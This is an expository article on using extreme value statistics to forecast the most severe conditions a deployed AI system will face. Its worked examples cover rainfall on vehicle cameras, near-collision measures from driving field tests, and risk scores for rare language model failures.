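# Forecasting the worst conditions a deployed AI system will meet with extreme value statistics

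## The question and the statistics it rests on

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the size and frequency of events rarer than any on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate the flood to expect once in a century from a few decades of river readings, and insurers use it to price very large claims. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. They test a system under thousands of conditions, but after release it will meet millions or billions, and the harshest of those will probably be more severe than any in the test. The question is whether extreme value theory can forecast how much more severe they will be, and so how wide a range of severities a stress test should cover before release.

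The gap in scale between testing and deployment is clearest for language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare typical evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployments that handle billions a day. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a chat model that usually refuses a harmful request but complies for about one prompt in every hundred million. A test of a million prompts has about a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

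A test record without failures does little to close this gap. *Mathematical Problems Raised by the Flood Disaster 1953* (van Dantzig, 1954) shows that if $n$ independent trials have never produced an event, one can assert with confidence $1-\alpha$ only that its probability is below about $\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$. At 95% confidence, a million prompts without a failure are still compatible with a failure probability of about three in a million, or 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts. Extreme value methods can do better because they use the severity of each observation, not just whether it passed or failed. An analyst fits a curve to how quickly the highest severities become rarer, then extends it beyond the largest one observed.

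The practice developed in flood and sea defence. Dutch engineers used to build dikes to the height of the highest flood observed. In 1939 P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted how often high tides at Hoek van Holland passed each height, and found a line he could extend to floods nobody had seen. In February 1953 the sea broke through the dikes and killed more than 1,800 people. A government-appointed committee then set the protection standard for North and South Holland at the sea level expected once in 10,000 years (Davison, Padoan and Ribatet, *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes*, 2012). The field's current reference work, the *Handbook of Statistics of Extremes*, has chapters on rainfall, wildfires, insurance claims and very long human lifetimes. Its two chapters on AI cover neural networks as tools for modelling extremes, not the extremes that an AI system meets.

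### Severe conditions and frequent failures

A forecast of how severe conditions will become is easy to confuse with a forecast of how often a system will fail. Take a self-driving vehicle whose cameras lose range in heavy rain. How hard it will rain on the vehicle during its working life depends on the climate, on where the vehicle drives and on how long it stays in service. The quality of the cameras has no bearing on it. How often the vehicle fails to see a pedestrian depends on the rain and the cameras together. If $f(x)$ is the share of driving time at rain intensity $x$, and $p(x)$ is the chance of a failure per hour at that intensity, then

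$$\text{failures per hour} = \int p(x)\,f(x)\,dx .$$

The analyst gets $f$ from a record of past rainfall and uses extreme value statistics to extend it beyond the heaviest rain on record. Neither the record nor the extension gives any information about $p$. The vehicle may fail far more often in drizzle under a low sun than in a cloudburst, in which case even a perfect forecast of the heaviest rain would be a poor guide to its failure rate. The forecast does identify rain intensities worth testing, and a stress test can then measure $p$ at those intensities.

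The language-model work of Jones and colleagues forecasts the other quantity. They give each query a risk score, a continuous measure of how close the system comes to failure. The score is the probability, on a transformed scale, that a response sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and they extrapolate from the highest scores. Because the score depends on both the query and the model, retraining the model changes the scores and the forecast. A rainfall record, by contrast, remains just as useful after a software update because it doesn't depend on the system. Schwarzer and Niekum make use of the score's dependence on the model by training models until the forecast is accurate.

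The mathematics is the same for both uses. It requires one number per observation, the severity variable, which can be a rain intensity, the length of a conversation or a risk score. The meaning of the forecast depends on which variable the analyst chose.

### The two limit theorems

The average of many independent draws tends towards a normal distribution, whatever distribution the draws come from, so long as its variance is finite. A similar result holds for the largest draw. Let $X_1,\dots,X_m$ be independent draws from one distribution and let $M_m$ be their maximum. As $m$ grows, $M_m$ drifts upward, so one has to rescale it to see its shape. If there are constants $a_m>0$ and $b_m$ for which $(M_m-b_m)/a_m$ settles down to a limiting distribution that does not collapse to a single value, then that limit belongs to one family, the generalized extreme value distribution:

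$$G(x)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

where the square bracket must be positive. For $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $\exp\{-e^{-(x-\mu)/s}\}$. The location $\mu$ and the scale $s$ only shift and stretch the curve. Its shape comes from $\xi$, the tail index. In practice the analyst cuts a long record into blocks, usually years, keeps the highest value in each block and fits $G$ to those maxima.

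The other theorem concerns every observation above a high threshold $u$. Such an observation is an exceedance. Under the same condition on the underlying distribution, the amount $y$ by which exceedances pass the threshold tends, as $u$ rises, towards the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X>u+y \mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

or $e^{-y/\sigma}$ when $\xi=0$. The tail index is the same number in both theorems, and Davison and colleagues give the link between the scales, $\sigma=s+\xi(u-\mu)$. The choice between the two is mostly about data. Yearly maxima throw away the second-worst storm of a wet year even when it was heavier than anything in the dry year that followed. A threshold keeps it.

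Both theorems give the only shape the limit can have, but they do not guarantee that a given distribution has a limit. Most continuous distributions in textbooks have one, but distributions of whole-number data may not. For this reason, Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, fit a discrete version of the Pareto model to counts of deaths. A severity variable such as the number of turns in a conversation may need the same treatment. Independence is not always required, since the extreme value distribution remains the only possible limit for many series whose neighbouring values depend on one another, provided that the series is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time.

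The theorems also describe a limit as the threshold rises, so they hold only approximately at any real threshold. Asai (2023) notes in *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* that the approximation is accurate when the analyst ignores almost all of the data and still has enough left. He suggests the top 5% as a typical cut. In a short record, a threshold high enough for an accurate approximation may leave too few observations to fit the distribution.

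### Three kinds of tail

A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, in which a few huge events outweigh everything else. Disaster losses have this kind of tail. Pacifici and colleagues collected 4,055 records of losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union between 1980 and 2023. The largest 5% of the losses made up 64% of the total, and the smallest 75% made up 7%. Far out in a heavy tail, doubling the size of an event divides its frequency by a fixed factor, $2^{1/\xi}$, which is only four when $\xi=0.5$.

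When $\xi$ is zero, the frequency falls by a fixed factor for each fixed step upward. Wemelsfelder's tides behaved this way. Van Dantzig gives a "halving height" of about 18 centimetres at Hoek van Holland, so a tide 18 centimetres higher came half as often, and one 36 centimetres higher a quarter as often. The rule holds exactly for the exponential distribution. The normal distribution belongs to the same class, as *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) notes, but its tail thins out faster than an exponential one at any finite distance. The lognormal also belongs to this class, and its tail thins out more slowly. A straight-line extrapolation can therefore be inexact even when $\xi$ is known to be zero.

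A negative $\xi$ means that the tail has an upper limit, at $u-\sigma/\xi$. For example, if a bus leaves a stop exactly every ten minutes and a commuter arrives at random, every wait between zero and ten minutes is equally likely, which corresponds to $\xi=-1$. The commuter's longest wait in a year will be close to ten minutes and the longest in a lifetime will be closer still, but neither can exceed ten minutes.

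Some authors write $\gamma$ for $\xi$, and some use "tail index" to mean $1/\xi$, so a large tail index in their work means a light tail.

### Return levels and design lives

A return level is the severity that conditions exceed on average once in a stated period, called the return period. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, define the $T$-year return level of daily rainfall as the amount that the heaviest day of any one year has probability $1/T$ of exceeding. The period can also be measured in units other than years. For a chatbot the natural unit is the query, so a return level could be the severity that one query in a million exceeds on average.

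It is tempting to hear "100-year level" as a level that will hold for a hundred years. If the years are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ years exceeds the $T$-year level is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)^{N}.$$

For $T=100$ and $N=10$ this is $1-0.99^{10}\approx0.096$, so a system designed for the 100-year level and kept in service for ten years has about a 10% chance of meeting something worse. The chance rises to 26% over 30 years and 63% over the full hundred. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026) works through the 30-year case for an offshore wind farm, which has a 0.74 chance of surviving its planned life. The same arithmetic applies to queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) multiplies the chances that each of $n$ queries stays below a risk threshold, then subtracts the product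 from one to get the chance that the worst query exceeds it. With a million queries and a one-in-a-million level, that chance is again 63%. A return level matched to the size of the deployment will therefore understate the worst case more often than not, even if the analyst estimates it perfectly.

Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes*, complain that people routinely read return periods as waiting times, when the decision concerns the risk over a finite life. The design-life level is the severity that has a stated probability of being exceeded at least once during the system's lifetime. Rootzén and Katz, who proposed it, give the invented example of a dike for which "the 2015–2064 5% highest water level is 11.5 m". A developer can usually say how long a system will stay in service and how large a risk is tolerable, so the design-life level is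 the more useful target for a stress test. While conditions are stable, a 5% chance of exceedance over ten years corresponds to a return period of about 195 years.

The return period $T$ calculated by counting years that contain an exceedance is longer than the average interval $A$ between exceedances, because one year may contain several. If exceedances arrive as a Poisson process, that is, independently and at a constant rate, Langbein's formula of 1949 relates the two by $1/T=1-e^{-1/A}$. An average interval of one year corresponds to a return period of 1.58 years, and an interval of 100 years to one of 100.5. Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, treat the difference as negligible above about ten years.

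### A worked example: rain on a camera

Suppose the maker of the self-driving vehicle has a record of the rain its cameras have operated in. The severity variable is rain intensity in millimetres per hour, and each storm contributes one observation, its peak. The numbers here are invented. The maker sets the threshold at $u=30$ mm/h and finds that an average of $\lambda=4$ storms a year exceed it. A generalized Pareto distribution with scale $\sigma=12$ mm/h and tail index $\xi=0.1$ fits the amounts by which their peaks exceed the threshold. The mean excess is $\sigma/(1-\xi)$, or about 13 mm/h, so these storms peak at about 43 mm/h on average.

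To find the 100-year level, start with the rate at which storms pass some higher intensity $x$. It is the rate of passing $u$ multiplied by the share of exceedances that go on to pass $x$:

$$\lambda\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The $T$-year level $x_T$ is the intensity at which this rate equals $1/T$. Setting the two equal and inverting both sides gives

$$\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x_T-u}{\sigma}\right)^{1/\xi}=\lambda T,$$

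and raising both sides to the power $\xi$ and rearranging gives

$$x_T=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(\lambda T)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

With $T=100$, $\lambda T$ is 400, so the maker wants the intensity that one exceedance in 400 will pass. Since $400^{0.1}\approx1.82$ and $\sigma/\xi=120$, the answer is $30+120\times0.82$, or about 128 mm/h. A 20-year record would contain only about 80 exceedances, so the formula extrapolates well beyond the data.

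How far it reaches depends heavily on $\xi$. The table keeps the invented threshold, rate and scale, and changes the tail index alone.

| Tail index $\xi$ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (heavy) | 84 mm/h | 128 mm/h | 185 mm/h | none |
| 0 (exponential) | 74 mm/h | 102 mm/h | 130 mm/h | none |
| −0.1 (bounded) | 67 mm/h | 84 mm/h | 98 mm/h | 150 mm/h |

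The three rows differ by 17 mm/h at ten years, which a maker with a short record might well attribute to chance. They differ by 87 mm/h at a thousand years, so most of the practical work is estimating $\xi$.

If the vehicle will serve for ten years and its maker accepts a 5% chance that it will meet heavier rain than the test covered, the illustrative design-life level is about 144 mm/h. For a 1% chance, it is about 185 mm/h. A fleet of a thousand such vehicles, far enough apart to meet separate storms, completes 100 vehicle-years in about five weeks, so the fleet's cameras will meet the "100-year" rain roughly ten times a year in total.

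### What the forecast takes for granted

The figure of 128 mm/h follows from the formula by algebra. Like any extrapolation of this kind, it depends on four premises to be a sound forecast of the rain.

- The record and the future follow the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assume this outright for evaluation and deployment queries, and point out that even data from a beta test cannot capture changes over time. As early as 1954 van Dantzig warned that slow changes, too small for a short record to reveal, "might play havoc with all statistical predictions".

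- The tail keeps its shape beyond the data. Davison and colleagues call this "an act of faith", and van Dantzig shows how it can go wrong. Someone throws a die many times and measures how high its top lies above the table, with a small error. The readings cluster around one edge-length and fit a normal curve perfectly, and by that curve a reading of 1.05 is practically impossible. But if wear has rounded the edges and corners, the die will now and then come to rest on an edge, at a height of about 1.4. Until it does, no reading gives any hint of it. Schwarzer and Niekum state the corresponding requirement for AI systems: the evaluation set must include the kinds of task that will produce the highest scores in deployment.

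- The analysis accounts for dependence. Extremes tend to arrive in clusters, and one storm can push ten successive readings over the threshold. An analyst who treats those as ten independent events will misjudge both how much evidence the record holds and how the danger spreads over time. The extremal index $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures the clustering, and $1/\theta$ is the average cluster size. Taking one peak per storm, as in the example, deals with clusters inside a storm. It does nothing about a whole fleet parked under the same cloud.

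- Nobody chooses the conditions in view of the system's weaknesses. Rain does not fall harder because a camera sees badly through it. A person who discovers that a certain phrasing defeats a chatbot's safeguards can send that phrasing a million times, and then how rarely it turned up in the past is no guide to how often it will turn up next.

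## Choosing what to measure

A severity variable can describe the world (rain intensity), the input to the system (the length of a prompt or a conversation), or how close the system came to failing (the smallest gap a vehicle left to the car in front). The choice determines whether the forecast can give a failure rate and whether it remains valid after the next software update.

### The world, the input and the margin to failure

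Forecasts of rain intensity and other properties of the world stay useful the longest, because they also apply to the maker's next model or a competitor's, but they do not give a failure rate. A weather station's record may need adjusting, because the station measures all the rain that falls on it, while a vehicle's cameras are exposed only to the rain the vehicle drives through. If the operator keeps its fleet indoors during storm warnings, the two rainfall distributions will have different tails.

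Properties of the input also carry over to a new system, though less reliably. A developer can count the turns in past conversations without running the new model, but users respond to the system they are using, and a chatbot that can follow a long discussion will attract longer ones. Past records also reflect the old product's limits. If it ended every conversation after 50 turns, the records contain no longer conversations, even though its successor may not have that limit. Similarly, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, review ways to shorten road tests and note that a driving system in continuous control of a vehicle can influence which situations it gets into.

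Of these variables, only the margin to failure can be extrapolated to a failure rate, because failure is a known point on its scale. Examples are the time left before a collision, the size of a prediction error and, for language models, the risk score. But the margin is specific to one version of one system, so a developer has to measure it again after every change. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, lists the large amount of data needed for each new version as the main weakness of statistical validation.

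Replaying old recordings through new software saves some of that work. Betschinske and colleagues describe replay as common industry practice, but a new sensor or mounting position still requires new driving data. Replay works best for systems that seldom act. Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018) point out in *TRUST-ME* that an emergency brake almost never changes the traffic around it, so a recording remains a fair test of a revised version. A system that steers and brakes constantly changes what happens next, so the recording no longer matches what the revised version would encounter.

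### Why the worst weather may not be the worst test

Whether heavy rain is the hardest condition for a vehicle depends partly on its sensors. In their review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) report that glare, shadow and low light degrade cameras, while lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works well in darkness but loses range in heavy rain, fog and snow. Ranking days by rain intensity may therefore suit a lidar better than a camera.

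Even where performance gets steadily worse with severity, the extremes may account for few of the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that rain above 100 mm/h takes up one driving hour in 100,000 and that the vehicle fails once in every 100 such hours, which makes one failure per ten million hours of driving. If light rain takes up one hour in ten and the vehicle fails once in every 100,000 hours of it, that makes one failure per million hours of driving. Light rain then causes ten times as many failures as the extreme rain, even though the vehicle's failure rate per hour is a thousand times lower in it.

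Engineers often test a collision avoidance system in the worst case and argue that it can handle any easier case. Åsljung accepts this argument for a function with a narrow job, but finds that for an automated vehicle it is often not obvious which situation is the worst, or how to argue from it to all the others. The vehicle's maker therefore has to measure failures in light and moderate rain as well as at the forecast extreme.

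### What a change of scale does

Rain intensity could enter the analysis in millimetres per hour or as a logarithm. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function and $Y=g(X)$, then

$$P(Y>g(x))=P(X>x),$$

so a storm that is the worst in a century on one scale is the worst in a century on the other. The tail index, however, can change. Take a Pareto variable, the standard heavy-tailed case, above a threshold $u$:

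$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{x}{u}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

For the logarithm $Y=\ln(X/u)$ this becomes

$$P(Y>y)=P(X>ue^{y})=e^{-y/\xi},$$

which is an exponential distribution with mean $\xi$ and a tail index of zero. The storms are the same, but the heavy tail has gone.

The choice of quantity to extrapolate can also change the sign of the tail index $\xi$. Let $T$ be the time left before a collision, and suppose that for small $t$ the chance of $T$ falling below $t$ is proportional to $t^{a}$. Both $-T$ and $1/T$ increase as a collision gets closer, but $-T$ has a tail index of $-1/a$ and an upper limit at zero, while $1/T$ has a tail index of $+1/a$ and no upper limit.

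None of this would matter to someone who knew the whole distribution. But an analyst with a short record fits an approximation above a finite threshold, and that approximation can be good on one scale and poor on another. In the illustrative rainfall record, suppose that storms above 30 mm/h exceed that threshold by exponentially distributed amounts averaging 12 mm/h. The 100-year level is then 102 mm/h. Taking logarithms first and assuming an exponential tail there gives an average excess of 0.30 on the log scale and, after converting back, a 100-year level of about 185 mm/h. Both calculations use the same storms and assume $\xi=0$. Estimating $\xi$ separately on each scale would bring the answers closer together, because the estimate on the log scale would be negative, but a short record gives only a rough estimate of $\xi$.

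### The distance to drive without extrapolation

The case for measuring near-collisions starts from the cost of waiting for real ones. Van Dantzig's bound, with kilometres in place of trials, gives that cost. If harmful events arrive independently and at a constant rate, a developer who wants confidence $1-\alpha$ that the rate is below $A$ per kilometre has to drive without an event for

$$\tau=-\frac{\ln(\alpha)}{A}.$$

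Betschinske and colleagues take their formula for the required test distance from ISO 21448, the international standard on vehicle hazards that arise without a component failure. Since $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3, showing fewer than one event per million kilometres at 95% confidence takes 3 million km with no event. A plan that allows for one event needs about 4.7 million km. The developer has to fix the plan in advance, because extending the test after a failure to improve the average raises the chance that an unsafe system passes.

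For rarer harms, the test distances become impractical. Åsljung's doctoral thesis, *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2022), notes that fatal accidents may happen less than once in 100 million km of human driving. Showing that a vehicle does at least as well would take 300 million km without a death, and a new release would have to be driven that far again.

### Near-collisions in 250,000 km of driving

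Åsljung and his co-authors at Chalmers University of Technology, Volvo Cars and the software company Zenuity tried to shorten the distance by extrapolating from near-collisions. They restricted themselves to rear-end collisions and compared two measures of danger. Let $d$ be the gap to the vehicle in front and $v$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The time to collision is $d/v$ if that speed stays constant, and a collision corresponds to zero. The Brake Threat Number is the braking needed to avoid contact as a share of the strongest braking available, which the researchers set at 9.82 m/s². If the vehicle in front is itself braking at a rate $b$, then

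$$\text{BTN}=\frac{b+v^{2}/2d}{9.82}.$$

Above 1, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision.

The two measures rank situations differently, so the choice between them affects which events count as extreme. When the vehicle ahead holds a steady speed, substituting $d=v\times\text{TTC}$ gives $\text{BTN}=v/(2\times9.82\times\text{TTC})$. With two seconds left and a closing speed of 2 m/s, as in a traffic queue, the Brake Threat Number is 0.05 and light braking is enough. At 20 m/s with the same time left, it is 0.51, or about half of the car's full braking power.

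Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2016), in *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, made the first comparison. They used radar and camera readings, taken 40 times a second, from about 21,000 km of driving by test drivers, mainly in Sweden. They kept peaks at least 30 seconds apart to avoid counting one encounter several times, and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to times to collision below 3.56 seconds and to Brake Threat Numbers above 0.22. The fit to time to collision gave a strongly negative $\xi$. Its return level flattened out at a value between one and two seconds, so the model predicted that these cars would never hit anything, even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval.

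The Brake Threat Number produced a positive $\xi$ and a lower confidence limit of 120,000 km between collisions. A test without extrapolation would have needed 360,000 km, about 17 times the distance driven, to support the same limit. The limit is still weak, since crash statistics gave a rough figure of one rear-end collision per 3 million km.

A field test of 250,000 km, mostly in Germany and Sweden, allowed a firmer comparison. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) judged the resulting estimates reasonable against crash statistics. In a longer analysis of the same test, *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) applied three automatic rules for choosing the threshold to both measures. The data contained about 130,000 peaks of the Brake Threat Number and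 140,000 of the time to collision, and the researchers checked the 600 most extreme of each on video.

The benchmark came from German traffic in 2014, when vehicles drove 740 billion km and had 2.4 million accidents. Almost 16% of those were rear-end collisions. Each involves two vehicles, so the researchers assumed that a car causes half of its rear-end collisions. That gives one collision per 3.85 million km.

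| Measure and threshold rule | Threshold | Exceedances | $\xi$ | Estimated distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake Threat Number, rule A | 0.337 | 176 | −0.085 | far longer than the benchmark; lower limit 3.74 million km |
| Brake Threat Number, rule B | 0.170 | 5,429 | 0.102 | 3 million km (90% interval 1.22 to 8.38 million) |
| Brake Threat Number, rule C | 0.190 | 3,477 | 0.130 | shorter than the benchmark, which lies inside the 90% interval |
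| Time to collision, all three rules | 2.43 to 2.48 s | 974 to 1,104 | −0.17 to −0.19 | no collision ever |

Time to collision failed again, partly because most of its 1,000 most extreme events happened below 10 m/s, in slow traffic where a car can stop almost at once. The extreme Brake Threat Numbers occurred at a mix of speeds much closer to that of the driving as a whole.

For the Brake Threat Number, all three 90% intervals include the benchmark. This is the best evidence so far that the method can work, but the comparison is loose because the benchmark describes average drivers, while trained and rested professionals drove the test cars, and their true collision rate is unknown. The lack of collisions in the test doesn't validate the estimates either, since at one collision per 3.85 million km, a 250,000 km test would contain 0.06 collisions on average. Rule B comes closest to the crash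 statistics, but its curve fits the most dangerous events poorly, with visible deviations above 0.4. A developer with a new automated system would have no crash statistics for choosing among the three estimates.

How much driving extrapolation saves also depends on the threshold. Rule A, which uses 176 of the 130,000 peaks, gives a lower limit of 3.74 million km. Nilsson and colleagues calculate that supporting this limit without extrapolation would take 11.2 million km of testing, 45 times the distance driven. The same calculation for rule B, which has a lower limit of 1.22 million km, gives a factor of about 15, still a large saving if the extrapolation is sound.

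### Later work on vehicles and roads

The Brake Threat Number is still in use. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) apply it to field data from Volvo Cars vehicles. They choose the threshold by optimising several criteria at once, then use the fitted tail to estimate a mean time between failures with a confidence interval. Such an interval accounts for uncertainty in the fit, but not for the possibility that the measure ranks situations wrongly.

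Comparing two systems is easier than estimating an absolute collision rate, but it needs a fair baseline. In *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, Morando used the Brake Threat Number to compare automatic and manual control of the distance to the car in front. Automatic control appeared riskier, which Morando attributes to unusually cautious human driving in the baseline.

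Åsljung's doctoral thesis proposes using the method after release, as a monitor that raises an alarm when a fleet's near-collisions suggest too many future collisions. In a fictitious development case, the monitor considerably reduced exposure to an unsafe release compared with counting collisions as they happened.

Other researchers use automated vehicles mainly as a source of traffic data. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used recordings that Waymo vehicles made on six arterial road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They calculated a two-dimensional time to collision, which allows for steering as well as speed, and kept the most dangerous value for each pair of vehicles in each 20-second block. An extreme value distribution whose parameters varied by site and with the vehicles' speed and acceleration scored 6 to 11%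 better than simpler versions on a measure of fit that includes a penalty for complexity. It therefore describes the near misses better, but comparing fit cannot show how many crashes would follow. The model also estimates the risk of traffic on a stretch of road, so it does not evaluate Waymo's driving system.

In a follow-up, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) extend the method to kerbs and medians. They analysed 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami using Argoverse 2, another public dataset from automated vehicles, and represented each vehicle as a rectangle of its true size. Their predictions scored 0.89 for conflicts between vehicles on open stretches and 0.75 for conflicts with kerbs and medians at intersections, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They define crash risk as the probability that the time to collision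 falls below a preset critical value, so the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely that value corresponds to real crashes.

### Whether near-collisions and collisions share a tail

Extrapolating from near-collisions assumes that a collision is a near-collision that went a little further. The clearest evidence against this comes from the 100-car study, a large American study of ordinary people's driving. Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, found a severe discrepancy between its near-collisions and its collisions in which a driver struck the vehicle ahead. Nilsson and colleagues recount that the 100-car data contained 384 such near-collisions and 14 collisions, and that the collision rate extrapolated from time to collision was 175 times too low. Almost all the collisions happened in slow-moving traffic, and the near-collisions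 in free-flowing traffic.

That result has several possible explanations. Inconsistent radar data left only 29 usable near-crashes, and software had selected the events using triggers such as hard braking, which would miss drivers who never braked. Nilsson and colleagues add the speed bias of the time to collision, which the earlier discussion had not considered. A better measure might remove that part of the discrepancy, but it could not correct for a difference in causes, where crashes happen because drivers in a queue are looking elsewhere and near-crashes happen because attentive drivers brake hard on the open road.

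Some of the evidence is favourable. A 2010 analysis by Guo and colleagues, which Nilsson and colleagues cite, found a strong relationship between the frequencies of crashes and near-crashes. Time to collision has also worked well for overtaking. In a driving simulator, nearly 1,300 overtaking manoeuvres produced nine head-on collisions, and extrapolating from the manoeuvres without a collision gave an estimate close to that number. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* uses the same measure, the shortest time to collision with the oncoming vehicle. An overtaking driver has limited time to get back into lane, so having two seconds left is about as dangerous in one manoeuvre as in another.

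In the 250,000 km test, $\xi$ changes from positive to negative as the threshold rises, and Nilsson and colleagues think the tail may therefore contain two distributions. Moderately threatening situations point to more collisions than average, and the most threatening ones to far fewer, perhaps because drivers brake harder when they notice real danger. They expect a smaller difference in automated vehicles, which would react earlier and more evenly. The Chalmers field data cannot test this because humans drove every kilometre.

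Some failures give no warning in the measure. Nilsson and colleagues mention a driver's heart attack and, for automated vehicles, the failure of one control unit when a backup is available. Late detection of an obstacle does appear in the measure, as a sudden high Brake Threat Number. An obstacle that the sensors never detect is a harder case, because the vehicle calculates the danger from those same sensors and would record no obstacle. If, for illustration, a forecast based on near-collisions gives one crash per 10 million km and undetected obstacles cause one per million, the forecast is too low by a factor of 11, and more driving of the same kind will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

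### What makes a good measure

Betschinske and colleagues call the use of extreme value analysis to reduce testing "very promising", but they report that the literature has no criteria for choosing the most appropriate measure of closeness to failure. Their one serious concern about validity is whether a given application meets the theory's mathematical conditions, which also depends on the measure. None of the ten approaches they assess can fully replace road testing.

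The driving studies suggest some requirements. Åsljung asks for a measure that varies continuously, has a definite value at which a collision happens or becomes unavoidable, and is comparable between situations. Time to collision is comparable between overtaking situations but not between those in ordinary traffic, which fits the conclusion of Salah and colleagues that no single measure is valid everywhere. They match the one-dimensional time to collision to vehicles travelling in line and the two-dimensional version to crossing paths. For conflicts with pedestrians they favour the time between one road user leaving a spot and the next arriving there, although nobody can calculate it until the danger has passed.

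Brake Threat Numbers from wet and dry roads are not directly comparable. The Chalmers researchers assumed full braking of 9.82 m/s², but a wet road offers less grip. If a car can brake at only 5 m/s² on a soaked surface, for example, it reaches its braking limit at a Brake Threat Number of about 0.5. In a record that mixes wet and dry driving, a hard stop on a dry road and an unavoidable crash on a wet one can then have the same number.

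When a system predicts a quantity, such as a price or a dose, its error can serve as the severity variable. Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, propose forecasting a model's largest errors this way. In their main demonstration, they generate points along a parabola with bounded random noise, fit a model to 50 of them, record its largest error on 50 more, and repeat this 10,000 times. They then fit an extreme value distribution to these largest errors to estimate how large the worst error in 50 predictions is likely to be. For linear regression, the average error was about 7 and the largest was typically around 20.

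One of their results fails the test of scale described above. They report a 95% level of 27.4 for the largest error and 465.7 for the largest squared error. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so the second level should be the square of the first, but the square root of 465.7 is 21.6. The parameters they list for linear regression also give 21.6, so 27.4 is probably a mistake.

In their comparison of models, the tail of the errors depended strongly on the system. On fresh data from the same parabola, $\xi$ was −0.07 for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and −0.52 for a single decision tree. The largest error was typically about 7 for gradient boosting and nearly 10 for the single tree, but the fitted upper limit was higher for gradient boosting, at about 13.5 compared with about 10. The limit for gradient boosting could be far higher than 13.5, because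 the confidence interval for its $\xi$ reaches almost to zero.

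## Estimating how heavy the tail is

In the illustrative rainfall example, tail indices $\xi$ of −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 give 100-year levels of about 84, 102, 128 and 231 mm/h with the other inputs fixed. Errors in those other inputs change the level less. Starting from $\xi=0.1$, a 10% increase in the number of storms adds about 2 mm/h to the 100-year level, and a 10% increase in the scale $\sigma$ adds about 10 mm/h. Raising $\xi$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 40 mm/h, and few records are long enough to distinguish those two values.

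### Five estimators on the same five storms

Suppose five storms peaked at 100, 80, 60, 50 and 45 mm/h, all above a threshold of 40 mm/h. These numbers are invented, and there are only five so that the calculation can be done by hand. A real analysis needs more. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) suggests at least 20 exceedances.

Hill's estimator, published in 1975, is the best known. It relies on the fact that taking logarithms turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one with mean $\xi$. The analyst divides each of the $k$ exceedances $x_i$ by the threshold $u$, takes logarithms and averages them:

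$$\hat\xi_{\text{Hill}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{x_i}{u}.$$

The ratios for the five storms are 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. Their logarithms are 0.92, 0.69, 0.41, 0.22 and 0.12, which average 0.47. The standard error is $\xi/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.21.

*Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) states that $\xi$ must be positive for Hill's estimator to be consistent, meaning that it converges on the true value as the data grow. The estimate is positive even when $\xi$ isn't, because every logarithm in the sum is positive. For example, waiting times for a bus that leaves every ten minutes have $\xi=-1$, but Hill's estimator applied to waits of more than five minutes gives about 0.39 on average. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) therefore warns against using plots of Hill's estimate as evidence that a tail is heavy.

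The estimate also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 20 from every storm's intensity and from the threshold leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but the ratios become 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, and the estimate rises from 0.47 to 0.76. Rain intensity has a natural zero, but temperature has one only in kelvin, and a language model's risk score on a transformed scale may have none. *A class of unbiased location invariant Hill-type estimators for heavy tailed distributions* (2008) discusses versions that remove this dependence.

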